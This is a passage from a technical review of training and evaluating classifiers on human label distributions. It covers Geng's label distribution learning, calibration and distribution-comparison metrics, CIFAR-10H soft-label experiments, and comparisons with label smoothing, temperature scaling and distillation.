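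Only one of Geng's 15 real-world datasets consists of observed shares of people's answers. It gives the percentage of Netflix users who gave a film each rating from one to five stars. Eleven others concern genes and involve no annotators. Their "labels" are points in time or diseases, and the degrees are levels of gene activity. For two sets of facial expressions, people scored each face on six emotions, and the degrees are their average scores rescaled to add up to 1. If every person scored a face as equally sad and angry, with no trace of the other four emotions, its distribution would be 0.5 for sadness and 0.5 for anger, even though no one disagreed. For a set of landscape photographs, ten people ranked the relevant labels, and an optimization procedure found the distribution most compatible with their rankings.

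Geng groups the algorithms into three families:

- Problem transformation turns each item into single-label examples, weighted by their degrees, and resamples them for an ordinary classifier. This is close to repeated labelling.
- Algorithm adaptation changes an existing method to accept distributions. The nearest-neighbour version finds the most similar training items and averages their distributions, while a neural network can use the degrees as its targets.
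- Specialized algorithms optimize the match between distributions directly. Geng's best one, SA-BFGS, combines softmax probabilities with the KL objective and a fast numerical optimizer.

Across the 15 datasets, SA-BFGS had an average rank of 1.07 among six algorithms when Geng measured KL divergence. Nearest neighbours averaged 3.40 and a resampled Bayes classifier averaged 5.73. SA-BFGS was trained to minimise KL divergence, but it also ranked first on every dataset by Chebyshev distance, the largest error on any one label. Geng suggests that resampling did worse on Chebyshev distance because a label with a small degree may never appear in the sample. The neural network in the comparison had only three layers, so its poor results have little bearing on current models.

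Estimating age from a photograph is the framework's standard example. Faces change little from one year to the next, but an ordinary classifier treats 25 and 26 as unrelated labels, and many datasets have few faces of any given age. Gao and colleagues replaced the single age with a bell curve over the ages 1 to 85:

p_j ∝ exp(−(j − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the labelled age and σ sets the width. With μ = 25 and σ = 2, the target puts about 0.20 on age 25, 0.18 on each of 24 and 26, and 0.12 on each of 23 and 27. One photograph of a 25-year-old then also helps the model learn neighbouring ages. To give a single answer, the model reports the average of all ages weighted by their predicted probabilities. *Towards Speaker Age Estimation with Label Distribution Learning* (2022), which estimates age from voices, notes that the method becomes ordinary classification as σ shrinks.

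The bell curve sometimes summarizes human judgments. For one collection of faces, Gao and colleagues took μ and σ from hundreds of people's guesses of how old each face looked. Where no such guesses exist, they choose σ themselves. A person's actual age is a fact, so a curve around it represents similarity between labels, not differences of opinion. Training on such curves improves age estimates, which shows that spreading probability can help but is not evidence that human disagreement is worth keeping. Label smoothing, which spreads probability evenly over all labels, raises the same question of whether the benefit of training on label distributions comes from human disagreement or just from spreading probability.

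Much of the newer work concerns targets that are missing or unreliable. For ordered labels, *D3O* (2026) tries to recover a distribution for each item when the dataset supplies only single labels, a task called label enhancement. *Label Distribution Learning with Biased Annotations by Learning Multi-Label Representation* (2025) addresses biased annotations, and *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) addresses training across several parties whose annotations differ in quality. Other papers focus on the model. *Enhance and Reuse* (2026), for instance, adapts deep forests, which stack layers of decision trees in place of a neural network.

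This research has influenced language processing less than the overlap in methods would suggest. Ignatev and colleagues observe that the two fields developed similar techniques independently, and recommend that language researchers borrow more of the existing work on smoothing and small samples.

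## How should predictions be scored when annotators disagree?

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's top answer matches the majority label. If three of five annotators called a post hateful, a model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as correct. If the two models always give the same top answer, their accuracy will be the same no matter how many posts they are tested on.

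Scoring only a model's top answers can hide a large improvement in how well it predicts the label shares. Bisharat and colleagues scored a model of cyberbullying severity before and after adjusting its output probabilities to fit the annotators' choices. Macro-F1, which scores only the top answers and weights rare and common labels equally, barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.682. The squared error between the predicted and observed label shares fell by about half, from 0.294 to 0.144.

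### Expected calibration error

Researchers most often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the model's top answer, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. If a bin contains 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.1.

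Baan and colleagues object that ECE penalizes a model for matching the annotators. In the earlier example, 100 posts each received a 3-2 vote for "hateful". The model that always predicts 0.6 has an accuracy of 1 against the majority label, so it counts as underconfident, with an ECE of 0.4. The model that always predicts 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01.

The same thing happens on real data. Baan and colleagues tested an "oracle" that predicts each label's share of the 100 votes on each SNLI item in ChaosNLI. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary single labels. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number, cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between RoBERTa's probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer items matched almost perfectly than before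 scaling. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so 0.03 is the best that temperature scaling could have achieved.

For comparison, they also built two stand-ins for a very good model, each reporting the share of each label among 20 of the 100 votes. The two had almost the same distribution of errors across items, while RoBERTa made large errors much more often, with or without temperature scaling.

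ECE against the majority label can be used to check whether a model's confidence matches how often a panel's majority agrees with its answer, but that frequency depends on the size of the panel. If 60% of the population would call a post hateful, one random annotator agrees 60% of the time, a majority of five agrees 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 agrees 98% of the time. The calibration gap of a model that correctly reports 0.6 therefore grows as more labels are collected per post, from 0 against single votes to 0.08 against panels of five and 0.38 against panels of 101.

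### Measures that compare distributions

The alternative is to compare the predicted probabilities q_k directly with the observed shares p_k on each item, then average over items. The common measures are:

- Brier score: Σ (p_k − q_k)², the squared error summed over the labels.
- Log score: −Σ p_k ln q_k, which is the cross-entropy.
- Total variation distance: ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|, the amount of probability on the wrong labels. Baan and colleagues recommend this one.
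- Manhattan distance: Σ |p_k − q_k|, which is twice the total variation distance.
- Wasserstein distance: the smallest amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along an ordered scale.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: the same formula as for the training loss, but with logarithms to base 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- Soft accuracy: Σ min(p_k, q_k), the overlap between the two distributions. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

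Suppose five people rate a comment as mild, moderate or severe. Three take it as a joke and choose "mild", and two take it as a threat and choose "severe". The table shows scores for three predictions, with the probabilities in the order mild, moderate, severe. All three predictions give "mild" the highest probability, so they have the same accuracy.

| Measure | Exact (0.6, 0, 0.4) | Overconfident (0.99, 0, 0.01) | Misplaced (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) |
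|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Log score | 0.673 | 1.848 | 2.149 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Manhattan | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wasserstein | 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 0.206 | 0.366 |
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The exact prediction scores best on every measure, but the ranking of the other two depends on the measure. The misplaced prediction does better on Wasserstein distance because "moderate" is only one step from "severe". The overconfident prediction does better on Jensen-Shannon divergence and the log score because it puts more probability on the label that three people chose and none on a label that nobody chose. The two tie on the remaining measures.

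### Scoring against a handful of votes

The observed label shares are usually estimates from a few people, and some measures handle such small samples better than others. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score when a model reports the true probabilities. The Brier and log scores have this property even when each item has only one vote. Total variation distance has it only when predictions are compared with the true label distribution, though Baan and colleagues say that it is proper too.

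Suppose 70% of the population would call a post hateful, and the test set contains one random person's vote. The total variation distance from a single vote is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label. A model that predicts 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, while a model that predicts 1 has an expected distance of only 0.30, so the measure rewards false certainty. With five votes, the best prediction is 0.8, with an expected distance of 0.167, compared with 0.173 for the correct 0.7. This distortion is small and continues to shrink as the number of votes grows. Manhattan distance and soft accuracy have the same flaw because they are rescaled versions of total variation.

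### Why the 2025 shared task dropped cross-entropy

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict how annotators split across the labels. Earlier editions ranked predictions by cross-entropy. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues replaced it in the 2025 edition (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) because of an analysis in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024). Rizzi and colleagues checked candidate measures against a list of desirable properties and found that cross-entropy can give "fairly paradoxical results", while Manhattan and Euclidean distance behave more intuitively, at least with two labels.

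Cross-entropy can score a prediction that gets the majority label wrong better than an equally distant one that gets it right. If the annotators split 60-40, a prediction of 0.9 for the more popular label has a cross-entropy of 0.984, while a prediction of 0.3 has a lower, and therefore better, cross-entropy of 0.865. Both predictions are off by 0.3, and both have a Manhattan distance of 0.6. Cross-entropy also includes the annotators' own entropy, which makes scores hard to compare across items but doesn't change the ranking of models tested on the same items. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a single item can dominate the average.

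The organizers used Manhattan distance for irony detection and natural language inference, where the labels have no order, and Wasserstein distance for ratings of sarcasm and paraphrase. One paraphrase item asks how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. The four annotators answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. Suppose a model predicts −2, 0, 3 and 4 with equal probability. Only the 4 matches an annotator's answer, so the Manhattan distance is 1.5 out of a possible 2. The Wasserstein distance is 1, or one step on the 11-point scale, which better reflects how close the prediction was.

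The new measures, such as Manhattan distance, are easier to interpret, but they are not proper when each item has few votes. The irony dataset has about five annotators per item, so a team could score slightly better by exaggerating the majority's share than by reporting its true estimate. Reporting the Brier score alongside Manhattan distance would expose this exaggeration.

### Which measures match expert judgment?

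Kurniawan and colleagues compared soft accuracy with a Jensen-Shannon score, defined as 1 minus the divergence so that higher is better, and proved that soft accuracy never exceeds this score. This can be shown one label at a time. Let s = p_k + q_k and t = p_k / s. The label contributes ½ s (1 − h(t)) to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where h(t) is the entropy in bits of a split between t and 1 − t, and ½ s |2t − 1| to the total variation distance. The entropy curve is concave, so it never falls below the straight lines that join its peak of 1 at t = ½ to its zeros at t = 0 and t = 1. This means h(t) is at least 1 − |2t − 1|, so the label never contributes more to the divergence than to the distance. Summed over all labels, the divergence is therefore at most the total variation distance. Soft accuracy is 1 minus that distance, so it is at most the Jensen-Shannon score.

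Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score can differ widely. If annotators split 50-50 and a model predicts (0.2, 0.8), soft accuracy is 0.7 but the Jensen-Shannon score is about 0.93. For a prediction of (0.4, 0.6), the scores are 0.9 and 0.993. Small errors barely lower the Jensen-Shannon score because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the error. A mediocre prediction can therefore have a Jensen-Shannon score close to 1.

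To find out which measures agree with people, Kurniawan and colleagues used a private collection of about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems, written by people seeking free legal help. Practicing lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law, such as neighborhood disputes or residential tenancies, applied to each one. The researchers trained RoBERTa and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 13 ways. They then asked 18 lawyers to compare the outputs of two training methods on the same problem and choose the more accurate one, both, or neither. Before each comparison, the lawyers picked the relevant areas of law themselves so that they had formed their own view.

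The lawyers made about 1,200 comparisons covering 445 problems. An algorithm turned their choices into one score per training method, giving more credit for wins over methods that won often. The table shows how well each measure correlated with those scores across methods. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.05).

| Measure | RoBERTa | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 on majority labels | 0.787* | 0.002 |
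| Macro-F1 on majority labels | 0.774* | 0.087 |
| Soft micro-F1 | 0.804* | 0.343 |
| Soft macro-F1 | 0.753* | 0.213 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.674* | 0.539 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 | 0.125 |

Soft micro-F1 extends soft accuracy to tasks where an item can have several labels. It is twice the summed overlap between predicted and observed shares, divided by the sum of all the shares. Entropy correlation measures whether a model is uncertain on the items annotators disagreed on. Its poor performance is unsurprising because it does not account for which labels they chose, so (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) count as the same prediction.

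Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft micro-F1 and the Jensen-Shannon score, but emphasizing soft micro-F1 because it is easier to interpret. The evidence for this is fairly weak. With RoBERTa, ordinary micro-F1 on majority labels did almost as well as the soft version. With Llama, no correlation was significant, and 13 training methods are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.539 from one of 0.343. The lawyers also judged which output was more accurate, and that may not be the output that best reflects how lawyers disagree. The researchers note that results from one dataset with several labels per item may not apply to other tasks.

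### Scoring a decision against everyone it affects

Many systems have to turn their probabilities into a decision. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and some people will object to the decision even if the model predicted the split in opinion exactly. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring such decisions by the proportion of people who would agree with them.

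Counting raw votes would overstate the objections, because some votes are slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore estimate each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked again and again with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a vote differs from the voter's primary label. With two labels, someone who answers the same question twice will give different answers with probability

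r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Some datasets contain repeated questions, which makes it possible to measure r. People contradict themselves more on contested items, so the researchers estimate f separately for items with different levels of disagreement. If p* is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share is p = (1 − f)p* + f(1 − p*), and solving for p* gives

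p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with any negative result set to zero.

Gordon and colleagues work through the example of a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. In their data, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments with similar votes, so f is about 0.18 and the corrected split is about 65-35, which leaves most of the disagreement in place. Finally, they draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected split and score the model's decision against each one. A model that flags this comment is right about 65% of the time, whereas an ordinary test would mark it correct.

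A model trained on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments had an area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) of 0.973 when tested against majority labels, but only 0.726 against the corrected labels. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance. The model's recall, the share of toxic labels that fall on comments it flagged, dropped from 0.827 to 0.499.

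An oracle that always gives the majority label does little better, with a ROC AUC of 0.734. Its recall is 0.494, so about half of all "toxic" primary labels came from annotators who were outvoted. In tasks with one decision per item, the oracle's accuracy was 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles, 91.1% for the CIFAR-10H photographs and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

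The oracle's scores are an upper limit only for accuracy, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the best that any classifier could achieve. Flagging more comments raises recall, and the real model's recall was slightly higher than the oracle's. A model can also beat the oracle's ROC AUC if it ranks comments by the share of people who find them toxic instead of giving only a yes or no.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. The oracle's ROC AUC was 0.697 with no correction, 0.734 when the researchers estimated f from repeated questions, and 0.806 when they estimated it from patterns across annotators. Changing the estimation method therefore made more difference than applying the repeated-question correction. The researchers also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most frequent answer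 as the primary label. The correction moved accuracy 27% of the way towards the value calculated from those answers, and ROC AUC 36% of the way. The method also assumes that an annotator would accept only one answer. Someone torn between removing a comment and keeping it might be content with either, but the method still counts one of the two decisions as wrong.

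## What did human label distributions do for image classifiers?

Much of the research on training image classifiers with human soft labels goes back to CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with about 51 answers each. Peterson and colleagues built it in 2019 to test whether soft labels help a classifier handle unfamiliar images and resist attempts to fool it.

### Half a million judgments

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten categories, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Researchers normally train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Peterson and colleagues collected new labels for the 10,000 test images from 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each sorted 200 images for $1.50. After excluding 14 people who did badly on attention checks, they had 511,400 judgments.

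The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which was one reason for choosing them. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 answers would show little variation. Even though these images are blurry, about 30% of them accounted for most of the uncertainty.

### Training on 9,000 images

Since only the test images had human soft labels, Peterson and colleagues trained on the 10,000 test images and tested on the 50,000 training images. They divided the 10,000 images into ten parts and trained ten copies of each network, leaving out a different part each time, so every copy learned from 9,000 images. They used eight types of convolutional network, which was then the standard design for image classifiers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the original CIFAR-10 labels.

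They also tested the networks on images that differed more and more from the training data. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contains animals and objects that only loosely fit the ten categories, such as a zebra labeled as a horse or an ibex labeled as a deer. The table shows averages over the eight networks, with cross-entropy measured against the single correct label.

| Test images | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, human soft labels | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, human soft labels |
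|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Human soft labels improved both measures for every network on every test set. Peterson and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy gain grew as the images became less familiar, from one percentage point on CIFAR-10 to two on ImageNet-Far. But the networks also made far more mistakes on ImageNet-Far, and the soft labels eliminated a slightly smaller share of them, about 4% compared with 6% on CIFAR-10.

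The improvement in cross-entropy is much larger. A cross-entropy of 2.9 means the network typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.06, while 1.8 means about 0.17. Networks trained on human soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Peterson and colleagues also measured second-best accuracy, which counts a network's second choice as well as its first. Human soft labels raised it by about 5% on average. This matters because mistaking a cat for a dog is more reasonable than mistaking it for a truck.

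The control networks learned from the original labels, not from the majority of the new votes, so part of the gain could come from corrected labels. That part is probably small, because the two sets of labels agree on 99.21% of the images and differ on only about 79.

### Are human labels better than other soft targets?

A network might benefit from any target that spreads probability over several labels. To test this, Peterson and colleagues first trained all eight networks on the usual 50,000 images with ordinary labels. They then continued training on 9,000 of the re-annotated images with one of five targets:

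- The original label.
- Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck.
- A class-level soft label, which averages the human votes over all images in a category, so every cat has the same target.
- The human soft label for the individual image.
- A sampled human label, drawn anew each time the image came up.

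The next table gives their cross-entropy, averaged over the eight networks. The first column is measured against the human soft labels of held-out images, and the second against the original labels of the same images. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar photographs with one label each.

| Training target | Human soft labels | Original labels | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
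| Original label | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class-level soft label | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Image-level soft label | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Sampled human label | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Image-level human labels clearly gave the best match to people's answers. Class-level labels come from the same votes, so the advantage over them shows the added benefit of knowing which cat images people confuse with dogs, beyond knowing that they sometimes confuse the two classes.

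The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10.1. Image-level soft labels beat the original labels for all eight networks, but mixup and class-level labels each beat image-level soft labels for two of them. On held-out CIFAR-10 images scored against their original labels, soft labels did slightly worse than the original labels for seven networks and tied for the eighth. Peterson and colleagues report that human labels did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but they do not report a gain. The accuracy gains in the earlier experiment may therefore depend on having only 9,000 training images.

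Networks trained on sampled labels fit human judgments as well as those trained on soft labels, and six of the eight did better on CIFAR-10.1. This is consistent with the earlier result that the two methods have the same expected gradient. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness from sampling may keep a network from fitting the training images too closely.

They also averaged the predictions the eight networks made before the additional training. This ensemble had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human soft labels, which was better than any single network before that training but worse than every network later trained on the soft labels. The comparison somewhat favors the human labels, since the ensemble never saw the extra 9,000 images. Stronger classifiers didn't always match people's answers more closely, as Shake-Shake, the strongest of the eight on the original labels,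 was not among the three closest.

### Do human labels protect against attacks?

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a network to misclassify it. Peterson and colleagues used two attacks that calculate which pixel changes will raise the network's loss. One changes the image in a single step, while the other takes many small steps and is much stronger.

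After the single-step attack, average accuracy was 24.5% for networks trained on human soft labels and 20.8% for those trained on the original labels. Human labels helped five networks, made no difference to one and hurt two. Cross-entropy was 2.8 with human labels and 5.7 without them. After the repeated attack, accuracy was 1% with human labels and 0% without them.

Peterson and colleagues conclude that human labels make networks much harder to attack. Their main evidence is that the loss rose more slowly under the repeated attack and then levelled off. But a less confident network has a lower loss whenever it is wrong, whether or not it is harder to fool. An average cross-entropy of 5.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.003 for the correct label, and 2.8 to about 0.06. At either probability, the network would usually choose a wrong label.

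Training on human labels gave some resistance to a weak attack, but the results fall well short of what researchers now expect of a robustness claim. A defense should preserve substantial accuracy under strong attacks, including attacks designed specifically to defeat it. Models trained on human labels kept almost no accuracy under the stronger attack, and Peterson and colleagues did not design an attack around the soft labels. They note that they added no explicit defense and that the repeated attack was expected to drive accuracy to zero.

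There is little later evidence on attacks. Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, cite a 2021 thesis by Tyrväinen that also found networks trained on CIFAR-10H's soft labels more robust than those trained on hard labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) instead uses the dataset to estimate how robust any classifier could be. It finds that people tend to disagree about the images that classifiers get wrong, and argues that such estimates should account for this.

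### Later experiments on the same photographs

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) repeated the comparison in *Same Target, Different Basins*, using the majority human vote as the control to remove the difference between old and new labels. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, from scratch on 8,000 images and tested it on the other 2,000, using ten random starting points. The table also includes label smoothing and reports calibration error as ECE.

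| Training target | Accuracy | Cross-entropy with human labels | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.626 | 0.060 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.553 | 0.098 |
| Human soft label | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.019 |
| Sampled human label | 87.0% | 0.505 | 0.019 |

Models trained on human soft labels again matched people's answers much more closely than models trained on the majority label, and their calibration error was nearly three quarters lower. Their accuracy was about one percentage point higher, which is roughly how much accuracy varied between starting points. Mixup was the most accurate method, so someone who cares only about the top answer may do better with it and avoid collecting 51 votes per image.

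Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the human distributions among the images before sampling labels from them, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. This confirms that each distribution has to belong to the right image, but it provides little evidence about the effect of disagreement, because the shuffle also gave most images the wrong majority label. The class-level labels in Peterson and colleagues' experiment are a better test, since they usually keep the top answer and remove only the differences between images in the same category.

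Soft labels helped even when they were made from only five simulated votes per image. The cross-entropy was 0.586, about two thirds of the way from the majority-label result to the result with all the votes. Training on labels sampled from those five votes lowered it to 0.560. Sampling also did better than soft labels at 10, 25 and 50 votes, although Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used only five starting points and the individual differences are not significant after correction for multiple tests. The sampled labels also need to change often. With all the votes, keeping each sampled label for 50 passes through the data instead of one raised the cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.669.

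Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tested whether the gains remain when a network already has good visual features. They trained only a simple classifier on features from DINOv2 Small, a pretrained vision model. To get more disagreement among annotators, they selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H images spread across the range of entropy. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence from people's answers from 0.596 to 0.406 and raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' from 0.353 to 0.493. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels, a difference well within chance.

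A pretrained network may also lose information about disagreement if its earlier training used only hard labels. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026), a frozen network trained on CIFAR-10H's majority labels was a much worse basis for predicting the human distribution than one trained on soft labels, although both predicted the majority label about equally well. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-S, where each annotator gave probabilities, a network's confidence during training followed human uncertainty more closely with soft labels.

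### Harder images and fewer votes

CIFAR-10H is an unusually easy dataset for annotators. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) assembled ten image datasets with several annotations per image, including plankton, seafloor animals, injured pig tails and MRI scans of varying quality. On average, 95% of the votes on a CIFAR-10H image agree with its majority label, the highest of the ten datasets, compared with 65% for the pig tails.

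Schmarje and colleagues tested 20 ways of preparing the labels before training a standard network on them. Median accuracy rose from about 55% when a tenth of the training images had a single annotation to 69% when all of them did. Collecting up to ten annotations per image added only about three more points. The predictions also matched the label distribution more closely and were better calibrated.

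With ten annotations per image, none of the more elaborate methods beat the baseline, which trained on the average of the votes. Pseudo-labelling with soft input labels had almost the same KL divergence as the baseline, while pseudo-labelling with hard input labels was worse by a median of 0.19. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the researchers had tuned the standard network to minimize the baseline's KL divergence with ten annotations.

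Grossmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison on two of these datasets. One consists of computer-generated circles and ellipses, some partway between two shapes or colors, so the correct label distribution is known exactly. The other contains microscope images of mouse bone with about 15 annotations each.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label |
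|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes | 82.5% | 91.0% | 0.414 | 0.039 |
| Mouse bone | 62.2% | 69.0% | 0.788 | 0.228 |

These accuracy gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10H. The generated shapes have no annotation errors, so correcting errors can't explain that gain. Grossmann and colleagues attribute it to the network's ability to tell clear examples of a category from ambiguous ones, a difference that majority labels don't record. The mouse-bone result is less certain because accuracy varied by about five to seven points across only three splits of the data, as much as the gain itself.

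For medical images, the evidence mostly concerns adjusting a model's probabilities after training. *TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CT scans of pancreatic tumors, whose edges experts often draw differently. It adjusted the output of existing models so that a probability of 0.6 at a point in the scan means that about 60% of experts would mark it as tumor. This improved calibration over standard methods and needed only a small set of scans with several expert annotations each, so a hospital may not have to collect many opinions on every training scan.

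Researchers often lack the individual expert labels needed to test such methods. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates nine dermatologists per skin image because the real readers' full annotations are not public. The simulation uses published agreement rates, but it gives every image with the same consensus diagnosis the same probabilities of disagreement. It therefore can't test whether a model recognizes which particular images would divide dermatologists, the kind of information that gave image-level labels their advantage in CIFAR-10H.

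## Does the gain come from human disagreement or only from softer targets?

Switching from majority labels to human soft labels can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with disagreement. Human soft labels often come from a new round of annotation with more people, so their most common answer may correct mistakes in the original labels. They also put less than full probability on the top answer, which may reduce overconfidence regardless of which items people found hard. The model may also learn from the disagreement on each item, for example which photographs of cats people mistake for dogs.

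These explanations have different practical consequences. A project that needs better majority labels can re-annotate its data and still take a vote, and one that needs less confident predictions can soften its labels with a formula. Voting loses only the item-level information about disagreement. To measure the value of that information, researchers compare human soft labels with methods that lower a model's confidence without them, mainly label smoothing, temperature scaling and distillation.

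### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a fixed share α of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

t_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where t_k is the new target and y_k is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. SORD, a variant for ordered labels, gives nearby labels more probability than distant ones, in proportion to exp(−d), where d is the number of steps from the majority label. The table compares the targets for two comments with the majority label "mild". The probabilities are in the order mild, moderate, severe.

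| Target | Five votes for "mild" | Three for "mild", two for "moderate" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) |
| SORD | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Human soft label | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |

Neither formula distinguishes the two comments, because both start from the majority label alone.

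Label smoothing can help even though its soft targets contain no information about human disagreement. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) tested it on datasets with one label per item. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy stayed at 80.9%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.071 to 0.035. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.024. *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) adds a theoretical argument that the right amount of smoothing can speed up training.

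A later paper, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), studied systems that reject their least confident predictions to avoid errors. It found that smoothing made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were wrong, and that stronger smoothing made it worse still. When only 1% of accepted predictions on ImageNet were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed models could accept almost no images.

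Label smoothing makes a model's right and wrong answers harder to tell apart because it lowers confidence most where the model is right. The usual gradient of the loss on each score is the prediction minus the target, and smoothing adds α(y_k − 1/K). With ten labels and α = 0.1, the added term on the top score is +0.09 if the top answer is correct, which pushes the score down, and −0.01 if it is wrong, which pushes the score slightly up. ECE can improve at the same time because it compares average confidence with average accuracy. Human soft labels might avoid this problem by lowering confidence mainly on items that people find hard.

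### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a model after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to calibrate classifiers. The user trains a model as usual, fixes its weights and computes its scores on held-out items. The user then chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy with the labels of those items, and applies it to every later prediction:

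q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If T is 2, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes its square root, so a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25) as the ratio falls from 9 to 3. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for one large network on CIFAR-100. Müller and colleagues compared it with label smoothing on three tasks, and temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE on all three.

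The temperature is one number for the whole dataset, so it contains no information about individual items. If a model gives two comments identical scores, their probabilities remain identical after scaling, even if annotators voted on them differently.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The teacher first learns from ordinary labels. It then produces probabilities for the training items, which the user usually softens with a temperature, and the student learns from those. The student's loss combines the ordinary labels y with the teacher's probabilities q′:

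(1 − β) H(y, q) + β H(q′(T), q(T))

where H is cross-entropy, q is the student's prediction, and β sets the weight on the teacher. Unlike smoothed labels, a teacher's probabilities vary from item to item. The teacher may give "dog" a probability of 0.1 for one picture of a cat and almost zero for another. This is item-level information, but it comes from a model instead of people.

Müller and colleagues tested whether a teacher's probabilities help beyond making the targets softer. They trained students on CIFAR-10 with either smoothed labels or a teacher's probabilities, and matched the two by the average probability on wrong labels. Students were more accurate with the teacher's probabilities when the teacher had learned from hard labels. If the teacher had learned from smoothed labels, its students did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

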